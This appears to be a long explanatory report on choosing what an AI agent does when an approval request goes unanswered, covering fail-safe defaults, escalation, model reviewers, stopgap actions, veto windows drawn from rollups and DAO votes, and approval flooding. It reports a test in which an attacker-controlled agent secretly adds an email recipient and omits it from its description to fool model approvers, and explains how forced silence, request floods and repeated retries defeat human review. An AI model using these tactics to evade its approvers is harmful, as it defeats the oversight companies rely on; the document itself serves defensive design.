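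The company's written default works on the main path, but four of the nine checks fail. The subagent is the most urgent problem. With proper review, the $18,000 invoice would earn the fraudster $900 on average, assuming the 5% pass rate from the earlier illustration. If the fraudster sends it in euros on a Friday evening, the subagent pays the full $18,000, 20 times as much. The fraudster needs no access to the company's systems to do this, and the company can prevent it by changing one setting.

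An outsider could get the same amount through the email fault, but would have to break the email service or happen to send an invoice during an outage. The fix takes longer because a programmer has to change how the code handles errors. In the meantime, the company could stop all payments that need approval whenever the email service is down.

The double payment is mainly a risk of honest mistakes, though a dishonest supplier could keep the extra money. The log fault prevents the company from finding out whether someone has already used the other faults, although it doesn't release any payments itself. The company should therefore compare past payments with the approvers' recorded answers, starting with foreign-currency invoices paid outside office hours.

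The results hold only for the software version and settings that the auditor tested. OpenClaw's documented default was to deny in January, allow in April and deny again in June. An owner who audited it in January and then installed updates could have had the opposite default by April without changing a setting. The company should keep the nine tests and rerun them after every update, change to the approval rules or new subagent.

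## Choosing a default that forced silence cannot exploit

An audit shows what an agent does when nobody answers, but not what it should do. Published designs, such as *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, tend to leave that choice to whoever installs them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running many agents together, requires only "the safe default defined by policy". The six main options are going ahead, refusing, waiting, asking another person, letting software review the request, and taking a small temporary step.

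### Why silence should never add to an agent's authority

Computer scientists have used a principle called *fail-safe defaults* for such choices since the 1960s. A system should allow something only if a rule permits it. The main reason is that people make mistakes when they write rules. If they forget to permit something, somebody who needs it complains and they fix the rule. But nobody complains when a list of forbidden things is missing an entry and the wrong person gets in.

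A broken approval channel is easier to notice when the agent's default is to refuse. Suppose a fault stops notices from reaching the finance manager. If the agent refuses unanswered requests, suppliers soon call to ask for their money. If it approves them, the suppliers have no reason to call, and the company could go for months without anyone reviewing payments to changed bank accounts.

An approver's silence may narrow an agent's *authority*, the set of actions it may take without asking anyone, but never widen it. An agent sends a request when it wants to do something outside that set. Approval adds that one action because a person with the right to decide has considered it. Silence involves no decision, and anyone who can delay a message or wait until Friday evening can cause it. If silence could also add an action, any of these people, including an attacker, could extend the agent's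 authority.

This rule is easier to apply than the robustness test because it doesn't require estimating and comparing what an attacker gains from silence and from review. The designer can ask whether the company would let the agent take the action without approval. If not, the agent shouldn't take it when an approval request times out. The earlier $500 weekly cap on unreviewed payments breaks the rule unless the company is willing to let the agent pay that much to changed accounts without asking. If the company allows that, an attacker could collect the $500 without touching the approval channel, so the company knows exactly how much it could lose.

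*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) applies much the same rule to a related failure. It drafts an internet standard in which a central service decides whether each action may proceed. If the agent's software cannot reach that service, the draft recommends that it perform no action that needs a decision. A looser setting permits reads and reversible actions from a stored list, but nothing that needs a budget or an approval. Under both settings, the agent can do less during the outage than before it. Products that follow the draft may also offer a setting that lets actions proceed without a decision, but not as the default. The draft is one independent author's proposal, so it doesn't show that the industry has accepted the rule.

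### Going ahead, refusing or waiting

If the agent proceeds when no one responds, an attacker who forces silence gets the whole action carried out without review. In the earlier illustration, this raised the average value of a $50,000 false invoice from $2,500 to $35,750.

On an ordinary day, going ahead costs almost nothing, which explains its appeal. Suppliers receive their money on time and nobody has to resubmit a request. But a company that accepts an action whenever the approver is busy doesn't really require approval for it. It could give the agent the authority outright and send the manager a notice, and then at least nobody would believe that a person checks every payment. (Announcing an action and leaving time for objections is a different arrangement, with its own weaknesses.)

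An agent that refuses by default drops the action when the timer runs out and records that nobody answered. A fraudster gains nothing by forcing silence, but honest requests are also dropped when approvers miss them. Suppose an agent makes 20 requests a day and approvers miss one in ten because of meetings. Two requests expire, and if each takes 15 minutes to check and resubmit, the company loses half an hour of work a day.

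Repeated attempts can reduce that drawback. In a sample program from the developer blog post *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026), an agent asks to make a simulated trade. The program allows five seconds for an answer and at most five attempts. The application that runs the agent sets these limits, so the model cannot raise them. The times are short because the program is a demonstration. With a realistic timeout, a second or third attempt may reach an approver who has just left a meeting, but repeated attempts won't help if an attacker can keep the approver from answering all weekend.

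The wording of a refusal also affects what the agent does next. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, and recommends telling the agent who or what refused and that the action did not happen. After a timeout, the agent should be told that nobody answered. Otherwise it may tell the supplier that the finance manager rejected the invoice. Joshi leaves open whether clear wording stops models from trying the same action in another form, so the approval rule has to cover those other forms.

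An agent that waits keeps the request open until somebody answers. Until then, waiting has the same effect as refusing for both kinds of attacker. But the request is still in the queue when the approver returns, so an attacker who wanted to stop a genuine payment has only delayed it. An attacker who submitted a false invoice may still get it approved, because the finance manager may find it on Monday among 60 others and rely on information from Friday that is no longer accurate.

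A second check after the approval reduces this risk. In *Faramesh*, a person's approval updates the system's records, and the system then applies all its rules again before releasing the action. Saha requires a similar check and also rejects any approval that arrives after the deadline. Suppose the supplier reports on Saturday that criminals have taken over its email, and someone blocks the new account in the company's records. The second check would stop the payment even if the manager approved it on Monday. The check can only use facts that somebody has recorded, though.

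Waiting causes little disruption on an ordinary day if the agent can do other work in the meantime, as in the *Agent-First Tool API* design. The main drawback is the backlog. For most payments, a company can combine the two defaults by holding the request over the weekend and refusing it if nobody has answered after, say, three working days.

### Asking another person

Passing an unanswered request to someone else is often called escalation. Microsoft's agent control specification lists it as one of four possible results of a policy check, along with allowing, warning and denying. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalation sends the decision to a person, an agent with more authority or another workflow, and the original agent stays suspended until a response arrives, even if none ever does. The company still has to choose what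 happens when the last approver doesn't answer.

A longer chain of approvers makes silence harder to force. Suppose, as before, that an attacker has a 70% chance of silencing one approver. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of silencing two is 49%, and of silencing three about 34%. But three managers who use the same mail server and have the same days off are likely to be silent together, so the chance stays close to 70%. Even with three independent approvers, an agent that paid a $50,000 invoice when none of them responded would give the fraudster more than $17,000 on average, compared with $2,500 under proper review.

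The substitute should also know as much about the decision as the first approver, or an attacker can force silence to reach an easier approver. Suppose the finance manager passes 5% of false invoices, but a deputy who knows the suppliers less well passes 20%. An attacker who silences the manager 70% of the time, and whose invoice then goes to the deputy, gains $7,750 on average. That is about three times as much as under the manager's review, even if the agent refuses when the deputy doesn't answer. For a changed bank account, a suitable substitute is more likely to be a colleague in the finance team than the manager's boss.

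Some companies require two approvals from the start. In an example from Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents, deleting data or changing live systems needs two approvals, with a timeout of 30 minutes. A fraudster then has to get past both people. But if only two people are eligible, an attacker who wants to block the action needs to silence just one of them. If the attacker has a 70% chance of silencing each person, independently, the attack succeeds 91% of the time. Two approvals therefore suit payments and deletions better than emergency measures.

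### Letting an automated reviewer decide

A company could also let a second language model answer when the person doesn't. The attacker then has to get past the model, and whether that is easier depends heavily on what the model reads.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 current models from nine vendors as approvers in October. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. When the models read only the agent's own description of the action, they refused 30% of the attacks. When they instead read a card that trusted software, outside the agent's reach, had produced from the action itself, they refused 98%.

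In one of the attacks, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent, which an attacker controlled, added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, but all 15 refused when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. The description was accurate except that it left out the copy, so reading it more carefully would not have helped.

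Every model caught more attacks with the card (90% to 100%) than with the agent's description (13% to 52%). With the card, the models did worst when the agent had replaced one value with another plausible one, catching 88% of those attacks. Leaving the agent's explanation on the card, with a label marking it as untrusted, made almost no difference.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none when they read the description. Most of these false refusals came from placeholder text that Kodathala and colleagues had put in messages and files to avoid using real content. The card displayed that text, and the models cited it as the reason for 88 of the 103 false refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders explain little of the models' success against attacks, since the models would still have caught 92% of them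 if every refusal that mentioned the placeholders counted as a miss.

Suppose an attack of the tested kind is worth $50,000 to the attacker, and a model reviews the request when no human responds. A model that reads the agent's description misses 70% of such attacks, so the attacker gains $35,000 on average. With the card, the model misses 2%, and the average gain falls to $1,000.

These figures don't carry over to the false invoice. In the test, the agent tried to do something the user hadn't asked for, and a careful reader could find the mismatch on the card. The invoice agent would be doing what its user wants, paying an invoice from a known supplier. The card would correctly show the new bank account, but not whether the supplier had really changed banks. Somebody has to call the supplier to find out. The test also used no human approvers, so it can't show whether a model would do better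 or worse than the finance manager.

An attacker can also keep changing the request until one version passes. At a miss rate of 2%, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a model often repeats its mistakes and its correct answers. The company should still count all attempts at the same payment together and stop accepting them after a few.

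Even an accurate model breaks the rule about authority if it can approve requests only after a person has failed to answer, because the agent then gets a permission through silence that it could not get while the person was present. The company can avoid this by having the model check every request first and also requiring the person's approval. At the weekend, the model could still refuse a request but couldn't release one. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's governance toolkit already works this way, since a language model's output cannot replace a required human approval. They also note that some agents send approvals to a model from the start. An attacker gains nothing by silencing a person in those systems, because the model has the same authority at all times.

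### When the attacker wants a refusal

Refusing, waiting and barring the model from approving all protect against an attacker who wants the action to happen, but not against one who wants to prevent it.

Suppose an agent watches a company's office computers for intruders and needs permission from the employee who uses a computer before disconnecting it. At 6:00 on a Saturday morning, the agent notices that an engineer's computer is copying customer files to an unknown address. It sends the engineer a request with a four-hour timeout. The request appears only on the hacked computer, where the intruder closes it. The engineer learns of it at 8:00 on Monday morning, 50 hours after the agent sent it. As in the earlier illustration, the files are worth $1,000 an hour to the intruder.

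If the agent refuses or waits, the intruder gains $50,000. If it disconnects the computer when the timer runs out, the intruder gains only $4,000, so disconnecting looked like the better default for the hacked server earlier. But that default gives the agent more authority when nobody answers. A different attacker, who wanted a healthy computer disconnected, could make it look infected and keep its owner from answering. If that computer ran the payroll, the company might lose more than it would have lost to a thief.

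A *stopgap action* is a small, capped, reversible step that a person has approved in advance for use while nobody answers. It provides most of the benefit of the full action without letting silence trigger that action. Here the agent blocks the computer's traffic to the outside world for an hour, leaves the data in place for investigators, and sends a second alert to a security team member's phone.

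The agent should start the one-hour traffic block at 6:00, when it sends the request, without waiting for the timeout. This keeps the stopgap within the rule, because the agent already has the authority to block traffic for an hour when it asks and gains no more if nobody answers. The approver can end the block early or turn it into a full disconnection. Acting at once also keeps the intruder from taking the first hour's files, worth $1,000.

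The stopgap's benefit depends on whether anyone responds. If the security team confirms the disconnection at 6:40, the intruder gets nothing after 6:00. If nobody responds until Monday, an hour's block saves $1,000 of the $50,000. The agent could renew the block every hour, but without a limit on renewals, it would keep the computer disconnected all weekend because nobody had answered. If the company wants that, a person should approve a longer block in advance.

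The right length for a block differs from one computer to another. Suppose the company loses $1,000 for every hour that a real theft continues, and blocking a healthy office computer at the weekend costs it $20 an hour. Blocking saves money on average if more than about 2% of alarms are real. For an online shop's server that earns $3,000 an hour, more than 75% of alarms would have to be real. This calculation counts the cost of blocking only for false alarms, since a hacked computer has to go offline sooner or later. With these figures, the company could reasonably approve a block of 50 hours for the engineer's computer and no more than an hour for the shop's server.

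A 50-hour block stops an intruder from sending the files out, but the intruder may still attack other computers inside the company. Also blocking internal traffic would prevent this, but a false alarm would then cause more disruption.

Payments have fewer useful stopgaps. The agent can set the money aside and tell the supplier that the invoice is under review, which may be enough to prevent a dispute. A small payment on account isn't a stopgap, because the company may never get it back. Saha's draft is not clear enough on this point. Its summary rules out any irreversible action without a person, but the detailed rule applies to the automatic tier without a budget and doesn't mention the tier that allows automatic actions within one. A budget limits the loss from an irreversible action but doesn't make the action a stopgap.

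### How attackers can abuse a stopgap

The calculation for the office computer assumed that most false alarms are accidents. Account lockouts show what may happen when an attacker causes them deliberately. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords to prevent repeated guessing. Like a stopgap, the lock is automatic, reversible and meant to do little harm.

*CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods from the US non-profit MITRE, describes how an attacker can deliberately lock a user out of an account. MITRE rates the attack as likely and says it takes little skill. Its example is an auction on eBay, where everyone could see the highest bidder's user name. Shortly before the end, a rival could enter wrong passwords until that bidder's account locked, then place a higher bid that the victim couldn't answer. MITRE calls the case famous but gives no date or figures,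 so the example doesn't show how common the attack was.

IBM X-Force's 2017 report on QakBot, a program that criminals used to steal from business bank accounts, provides better evidence of the damage from lockouts. QakBot tried to spread through company networks by guessing passwords. At several companies that IBM's investigators worked with, this locked hundreds to thousands of accounts in quick succession, and employees could no longer reach their computers or the company's servers. The lockouts were probably a side effect, since the criminals wanted money, but the same kind of event could stop approvers across a whole company from answering requests.

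This exposure was still present in 2024, when Cisco Talos' *Large-scale brute-force activity targeting VPNs, SSH services* reported a worldwide increase in automated password guessing against remote-access services and warned that these attempts could lock accounts or make services unavailable.

An attacker could exploit the agent's traffic block in the same way. If the agent may block any computer for an hour, false alarms on 400 computers at 9:00 on a Monday would cut 400 people off from customers and suppliers. The company can limit the agent to blocking five computers at a time, but an attacker could then trigger five false alarms before stealing files from a sixth. Saha describes a similar weakness in spending limits, where software can reserve the whole budget and never use it. In Saha's draft, the system releases the reserved money after a deadline and records that it did so. A deadline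 frees unused places under a limit, but an attacker who keeps raising alarms can take them again.

Experience with lockouts suggests that a block should end without anyone's help. NIST's catalogue of security controls notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because attackers could use them to deny service. OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide to testing web applications, suggests 5 to 30 minutes as a compromise for passwords, and considers unlocking by an administrator more secure but less convenient. But relying on a person to end an agent's stopgap block would be a mistake, because an attacker who can silence the approver could then keep a healthy computer offline.

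Only part of MITRE's advice on overly strict lockouts suits the agent. MITRE recommends looking at where login attempts come from as well as which account they target. The agent can similarly require evidence from two places that one attacker is unlikely to control, such as the computer's own security software and the company's network equipment. MITRE also suggests lockouts that grow longer with each wrong password until the account is locked completely. If the agent's stopgap block worked this way, an attacker could make an hour's block permanent by repeating the false alarm.

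IBM X-Force advises companies to keep an emergency account for restoring service and to automatically report any attempt to use it. A company with a network agent needs an equivalent way to lift blocks when the normal approval channel is down. It should also exempt the computers that carry approval requests from the agent's stopgaps, or first set up a second route for those requests. Otherwise, a false alarm about the mail server could make the agent block the requests it is waiting for people to answer.

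### Comparing the defaults

The table lists what each default gives to an attacker who can force silence. The fourth column gives the cost when nobody is attacking.

| Default | Gain for someone who wants the action | Gain for someone who wants to prevent it | Cost on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | The whole action, without review | A delay until the timeout | Almost none |
| Refuse | None | The action doesn't happen | Staff resubmit missed requests |
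| Wait | None during the silence, but a chance of a careless approval later | A delay for as long as the silence lasts | Requests pile up |
| Ask another person | A possibly easier approver, then whatever the last default gives | Whatever the last default gives, if everyone in the chain is silent | More people interrupted |
| Let a model approve or refuse | Any action the model wrongly approves | Any action the model wrongly refuses | Some harmless requests refused |
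| Take a stopgap, then refuse | The stopgap, up to its cap | Whatever the stopgap doesn't prevent, and everything after it ends | Short, needless interruptions |

For payments to changed accounts, a hold followed by a refusal is the best of these defaults. For containing an intruder, a stopgap followed by a refusal is better, provided that somebody can respond before the stopgap ends or that a long block does little harm.

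No row has "none" in both middle columns. The stopgap comes closest, but it leaves a gap when the silence outlasts the longest block the company can tolerate. For the shop's server, that gap is 49 of the 50 hours. No default can protect those hours, because continuing the block helps a saboteur and lifting it helps a thief, so the company needs a person who can answer.

Some actions have no useful stopgap. Suppose an agent has prepared a binding bid for a contract, due by midnight on Saturday. It can't submit half a bid, and the company can't withdraw the bid on Monday. If the agent submits the bid when the approver doesn't answer, someone who has tampered with the price can commit the company to a ruinous contract. If the agent doesn't submit it, a rival can win the contract by keeping the approver from answering. The company can avoid this by approving a price range on Friday, while the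 approver is at work, so that the agent has authority to bid before anyone can force silence. If the need for a decision arises only on Saturday evening, the designer can choose which of the two losses to risk but cannot rule out both.

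## Letting an action go ahead unless someone objects

An agent can also announce what it will do, wait for a set time, called a *veto window*, and then do it unless somebody objects. An invoice agent with a four-hour veto window would tell the finance manager on Friday afternoon that it was about to pay $18,000 into the supplier's new account. If the manager didn't reply, the agent would pay that evening.

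Letting an action go ahead unless someone objects is attractive because most requests are harmless. If one request in 20 is wrong, a manager writes one reply instead of 20, and work continues while they are in meetings or on holiday. The manager still has to read all 20, though, and nothing shows whether they did.

In software, a veto window works the same way as an approval request that defaults to going ahead, so it also fails the robustness test. The attacker only has to block one objection. The attack is also harder to notice, because silence is the normal result and a blocked objection looks the same as no objection.

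A veto window therefore gives the agent more authority when nobody responds, which the earlier rule forbids. The best argument for an exception is that silence can be good evidence that nobody objects, if an objection would have got through. Blockchain developers have had to work out when that is true, because they use veto windows to protect billions of dollars from strangers.

### How optimistic rollups accept a result

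Ethereum is a public ledger that thousands of separately run computers maintain. Using it directly is slow and expensive, so systems called rollups process transactions elsewhere and post the results to it. An *optimistic* rollup accepts each result unless somebody challenges it. The three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

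The documentation from Arbitrum sets out the process:

1. Arbitrum posts its users' transactions to Ethereum in compressed batches, so anyone can rerun them and work out the correct result.
2. About once an hour, a participant posts a claim about the result, backed by a large deposit.
3. Anyone who gets a different result has about seven days to post a rival claim.
4. If nobody does, the claim becomes final, and users can withdraw money that depends on it.
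5. If somebody does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation. Ethereum checks that step itself, and the losing side forfeits its deposit.

One honest challenger with enough money for the dispute can defeat a false claim, however many people support it. A dispute can take another seven days, so a last-minute challenge delays withdrawals by up to 14 days.

An attacker who wants a false claim to become final only needs to keep challenges off Ethereum until the window closes, as Fox, Pai and Resnick (2023) pointed out in *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions*. The designers made the window a week long to leave time to respond to an attack in which a majority of Ethereum's validators, the participants who add new entries to the ledger, refuse to include challenges. This is the explanation given in *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship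 attacks* by L2BEAT, a group that rates the security of rollups, which says many people wrongly think the week reflects how long a dispute takes. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the attack, five days to organise and release a version of Ethereum that excludes the attackers, and one day to make the challenge.

An attacker can block objections intermittently, so the objection window must be longer than all the interruptions combined. *Dave* (2024), a design for settling rollup disputes, allows for about a week of censorship in total, whether it happens all at once or in pieces. L2BEAT estimates that an honest party may need 35 moves to win a dispute, so delaying each move by about five hours would use up the whole week.

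Arbitrum's window is about 6.4 days, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, which is shorter than its designers intended. The software measures the window in blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* explains that the setting assumed 13 seconds per block, but Ethereum later moved to 12. This unintentionally shortened the window by more than half a day.

### What blocking a challenge would cost

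An attacker without a majority could bribe validators instead. For each block, one randomly chosen validator normally decides which transactions to include. Berger and colleagues, three of whom work for Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, modelled this as a bidding contest in which the challenger offers a fee in each block for including the next move. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out, and whoever wins the block pays.

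Suppose the window has T blocks, the challenger needs to get N moves in, and the challenger has D dollars. The challenger can offer D/N every time. The attacker can let N − 1 moves through without losing, but has to match the offer in all the other blocks, so the attack costs at least

(T − N + 1) × D/N.

A week has about 50,000 blocks, and an honest party needs at most about 60 moves. The attacker therefore needs about 832 times as much money as the challenger. Berger and colleagues assumed an attacker with $10 billion, roughly the total that could be stolen from Arbitrum, and calculated that the challenger would need about $12 million.

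They also considered the estimated 2% of validators whose software includes the transactions that pay the highest fees. To keep a challenge out of these validators' blocks, the attacker must fill almost all of each block with transactions that pay more, which costs about 60 times what the challenger spends. This lowers the budget the challenger needs to $5.6 million. If about 20 participants could each add the challenge to a block, less than $1 million would be enough. These results come from a simplified model that leaves out part of Ethereum's fees, not from observed attacks.

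L2BEAT drew on the same analysis when it lowered its minimum window from seven days to five for rollups in its middle security tier. The five days include one to overcome bribery and four for network failures. L2BEAT dropped the protection against a dishonest majority because a small council can already change these rollups instantly, which makes the council a more likely target. Rollups in the top tier still need seven days.

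Someone has to challenge every false claim, and a false claim can become final if challengers don't have the money to fund every dispute when an attack comes. Base gave this as a reason for changing its system. According to L2BEAT, it switched in May 2026 to one that uses two kinds of proof, one from secure hardware and one mathematical. Base now shortens the wait when it has more evidence that a claim is correct. Since June, a claim with one proof waits five days and a claim with both waits one day, according to Base's upgrade notes.

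Felten's *Reducing challenge times in rollups* proposed shortening the wait when there is evidence that challenges could get through. If Ethereum's records showed too few missing blocks for a majority to have been suppressing challenges, the rollup could accept a result within hours. Otherwise it would wait the full week. L2BEAT reports that the idea was dropped in 2024 because of a possible attack, but waiting longer when the test is inconclusive is a sound fallback.

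A seven-day window wouldn't give a company the same protection as it gives on Ethereum. An attacker on Ethereum has to pay again to keep objections out of each new block, so a longer window makes the attack more expensive. But someone who has secretly changed the finance manager's mail filter can block objections for a month as easily as for an hour.

### Two disputed votes

Blockchain projects also let holders of digital tokens vote on how to spend money or change the software. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 such organisations. Only two, Lido and Frax, hold votes in which a proposal passes unless enough people oppose it. The others need enough votes in favour, as did the two projects discussed below. Those later cases are still useful because people had a limited time to stop a proposal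 they had seen.

#### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk issued a digital currency, the Bean, meant to stay close to one dollar. An emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority change Beanstalk's software 24 hours after a proposal. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used this procedure to take about $77 million of users' assets, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations like Beanstalk, puts the total damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The founders explained that the $77 million figure leaves out the Beans.

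In a call whose transcript Beanstalk published, the founders said that they had seen the attacker's two proposals during the 24-hour window. The proposals seemed to send 250,000 Beans to Ukraine, and nobody had ever submitted one without the development team's knowledge before. The founders found this strange but did nothing, partly because they trusted the voting system. One proposal contained readable code for a donation, and they took the other for a duplicate.

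*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that nobody could review the harmful code during the 24 hours because the attacker had not yet put it on Ethereum. When the 24 hours were over, the attacker published the code, voted, passed the proposal and took the money in a single transaction. The attacker got 67% of the voting power with a flash loan of about $1 billion, a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction.

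A longer wait before the vote might have given someone time to become suspicious, but they would still have seen only an incomplete announcement. A wait between the vote and the payment would have helped more, because people could have seen the final code and the attacker's sudden majority before any money moved. Beanstalk later put a group of seven people in charge of carrying out decisions, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022). Five of them have to sign, and they check that each proposal does what its description claims.

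#### Compound's Proposal 289, July 2024

Compound is a lending service whose token, COMP, gives its holders votes. In July 2024, an investor known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound to place 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million or 5% of its treasury, in their investment product for a year. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Voting opened at 11:40 on a Thursday night and ended that Sunday. ForkLog's *Compound Community Suspects Governance Attack* reported that only 57 accounts voted.

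People still disagree about whether this was an attack. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, said that in his personal opinion it could be considered one, according to The Defiant's *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale of Engineering Governance Attack*. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* reports that Humpy had rejected such accusations during an earlier attempt. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* reports that the two sides reached a truce within two days of the vote.

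Opponents lost by 48,555 votes, less than 4% of the total, so a few large holders who were away that weekend could have changed the result. There is no proof that any were away, and Humpy's supporters had to vote over the same weekend. The repeated attempts are more informative than the timing. Two earlier requests had failed, one in May for 92,000 COMP and another in mid-July, which *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* suggests was meant to show how many votes the opponents could gather. Humpy needed to win only once, so opponents had to turn out every time. Whoever watches a veto window has the same problem if an attacker can keep announcing the same payment.

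Some organisations have rules against late surprises in votes. Pahari and colleagues found three that extend a vote by two days if it reaches the minimum turnout late. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. An agent could similarly restart its veto window whenever the announced action changes.

### Lazy consensus at Apache

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source software projects, uses a much gentler version of the veto window called *lazy consensus*. A contributor announces a plan on a public mailing list, usually waits 72 hours, and goes ahead if nobody objects, on the principle that "silence gives assent". The foundation also recommends at least 72 hours for votes so that people everywhere can take part.

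This works without deposits or bidding contests because contributors to a project often know each other, many people read the list, and they can usually undo a bad change to the code. Contributors can't use the method for code in projects that require review before a change, and a new release needs at least three explicit votes in favour. The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* gives releases as the example of an important decision that needs a vote because it is hard to reverse. Apache's experience supports veto windows for everyday work among colleagues, but provides little evidence of how they hold up against an attacker.

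Apache also protects against careless objections by counting a veto on a code change only if it comes with a technical reason. Arbitrum's deposits have a similar effect, since a false challenge costs money. A company needs similar protection, because anyone who can fake an objection can stop a genuine payment. It could accept objections only from staff who have logged in and given a reason.

### When a veto window is defensible

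Silence is good evidence that nobody objects only if someone could have objected and the objection would have reached the agent. This calls for several independent watchers, each able to stop the action alone.

With the invented figures from the earlier invoice example (a 70% chance of silence and a 5% chance of missing the fraud), each watcher objects 28.5% of the time. If they all act independently, it takes nine of them to bring the attacker's average gain from a $50,000 invoice below the $2,500 expected under the manager's ordinary review. If each watcher leaves half of the announcements to the others, it takes 20. Arbitrum acknowledges this kind of free-riding among its own watchers. If all nine share one mail server, an attacker can silence them as easily as one person, and the average gain stays at $35,000 or more.

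The watchers also need proof that the agent published the announcement, and the announcement has to include everything the agent will do. Beanstalk's proposals were public but incomplete. An invoice announcement that gave the supplier's name and the amount but not the new bank account would be incomplete in the same way.

The objection window must last longer than any blockade the attacker can afford. Where the attacker must keep paying to block the channel, as on Ethereum, a company can compare that cost with the value of the action. Where the attacker pays only once, the company should do as L2BEAT does and add up the time needed to notice the blockade, repair the channel and object. If those take one, two and one working days, the window should be at least four working days, and the timer should count only hours when somebody is on duty.

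Finally, somebody should be able to reverse the action. Rollups don't meet this condition, since a thief who withdraws the money can keep it. They compensate with public records, a long window and a rule that one challenger is enough. Apache uses a short wait and weaker protection for decisions that people can mostly undo.

The finance manager and the four-hour window fail on every count:

| Condition | One finance manager, four-hour window | What would have to change |
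|---|---|---|
| Many independent watchers | One person, on one phone | About nine people who check separately and don't share a channel |
| Proof of a complete announcement | A log entry that the agent sent an email | Evidence that the full notice, with the bank account, reached the watchers |
| A window longer than any affordable blockade | It runs out on Friday evening, and waiting for that costs nothing | At least four working days |
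| A reversible action | The money may be gone by Monday | A payment that the bank can reliably recall |

Pahari and colleagues explain that when proposals pass unless people oppose them, only trusted members should be able to submit one. Otherwise, an attacker can exhaust the community with harmful proposals that it has to keep checking. The company's agent is open to the same attack, because anyone who can email the company an invoice can make the agent announce a payment.

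A company with one approver should therefore not use a veto window in place of approval for payments to changed accounts. It could use one for work that is easy to undo, such as filing invoices or correcting a supplier's address in a draft. It could also add a veto window after approval. The finance manager would approve the $18,000 payment as before, and the agent would then tell the whole finance team and wait a day before sending the money. A fraudster who silenced the team would gain only what the manager had already approved, and any colleague who knew that the supplier hadn't changed banks could still stop the payment.

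## Keeping a flood of requests from deciding the outcome

Approval requests and veto windows both depend on people having time to read what the agent sends them, and a flood of requests leaves them too little. Suppose a company has two approvers who can each review 15 requests an hour. An attacker gets the agent to raise 300 requests at once, each with a two-hour timeout. The approvers can review 60 of them in time, and the default applies to the other 240.

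If the agent goes ahead when nobody answers, a fraudster can send 299 junk invoices and then the false one, which the agent will pay before anyone reads it. If the agent refuses when nobody answers, the 240 expired requests earn the fraudster nothing, but a genuine request queued just behind the flood expires too. Somebody who wants to stop a payment, or to keep a hacked server connected, can therefore do it by sending 300 emails.

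The 240 requests from a single burst expire and leave the queue after two hours, when a genuine request that arrived an hour after the flood still has an hour left. To keep genuine requests from being reviewed, the attacker has to keep sending more. At 150 requests an hour, the approvers can review only about one in five, genuine or not. The company would need ten approvers to keep up, and the attacker could overwhelm them too by sending more email.

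Changing the order of review doesn't help much. An attacker can fill the front of an oldest-first queue by sending junk early, or of a newest-first queue by continuing to send it. Sorting by risk, which OWASP recommends, works only if the attacker can't make junk look risky, for example by simply raising the amount on a fake invoice from $90 to $90,000.

The approvers could instead try to read every request. They have four hours between them, or 48 seconds for each of the 300 requests. No request then times out, but the approvers may carelessly approve something the attacker wants.

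### What people miss when the prompts keep coming

The most direct measurement of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and in August it began replacing most of the agent's permission prompts with an automated check.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

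The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the check's rate stayed level.

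A finance manager would probably do better than these testers, who weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A shell command is also harder to read than an invoice. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain part of the decline. Still, 13.6% is far below the 95% that the earlier invoice examples assumed. If approvers passed 86% of false invoices, a $50,000 invoice would be worth about $43,000 to a fraudster with the review in place, and an agent that paid unreviewed invoices would add less than $7,000 to that. A company with approvers like these should improve the review before working on the timeout.

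Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of that difference must be taste, since people have opinions about plans. Still, it suggests that users can say no, and that they do so more often when a question is about something they recognise.

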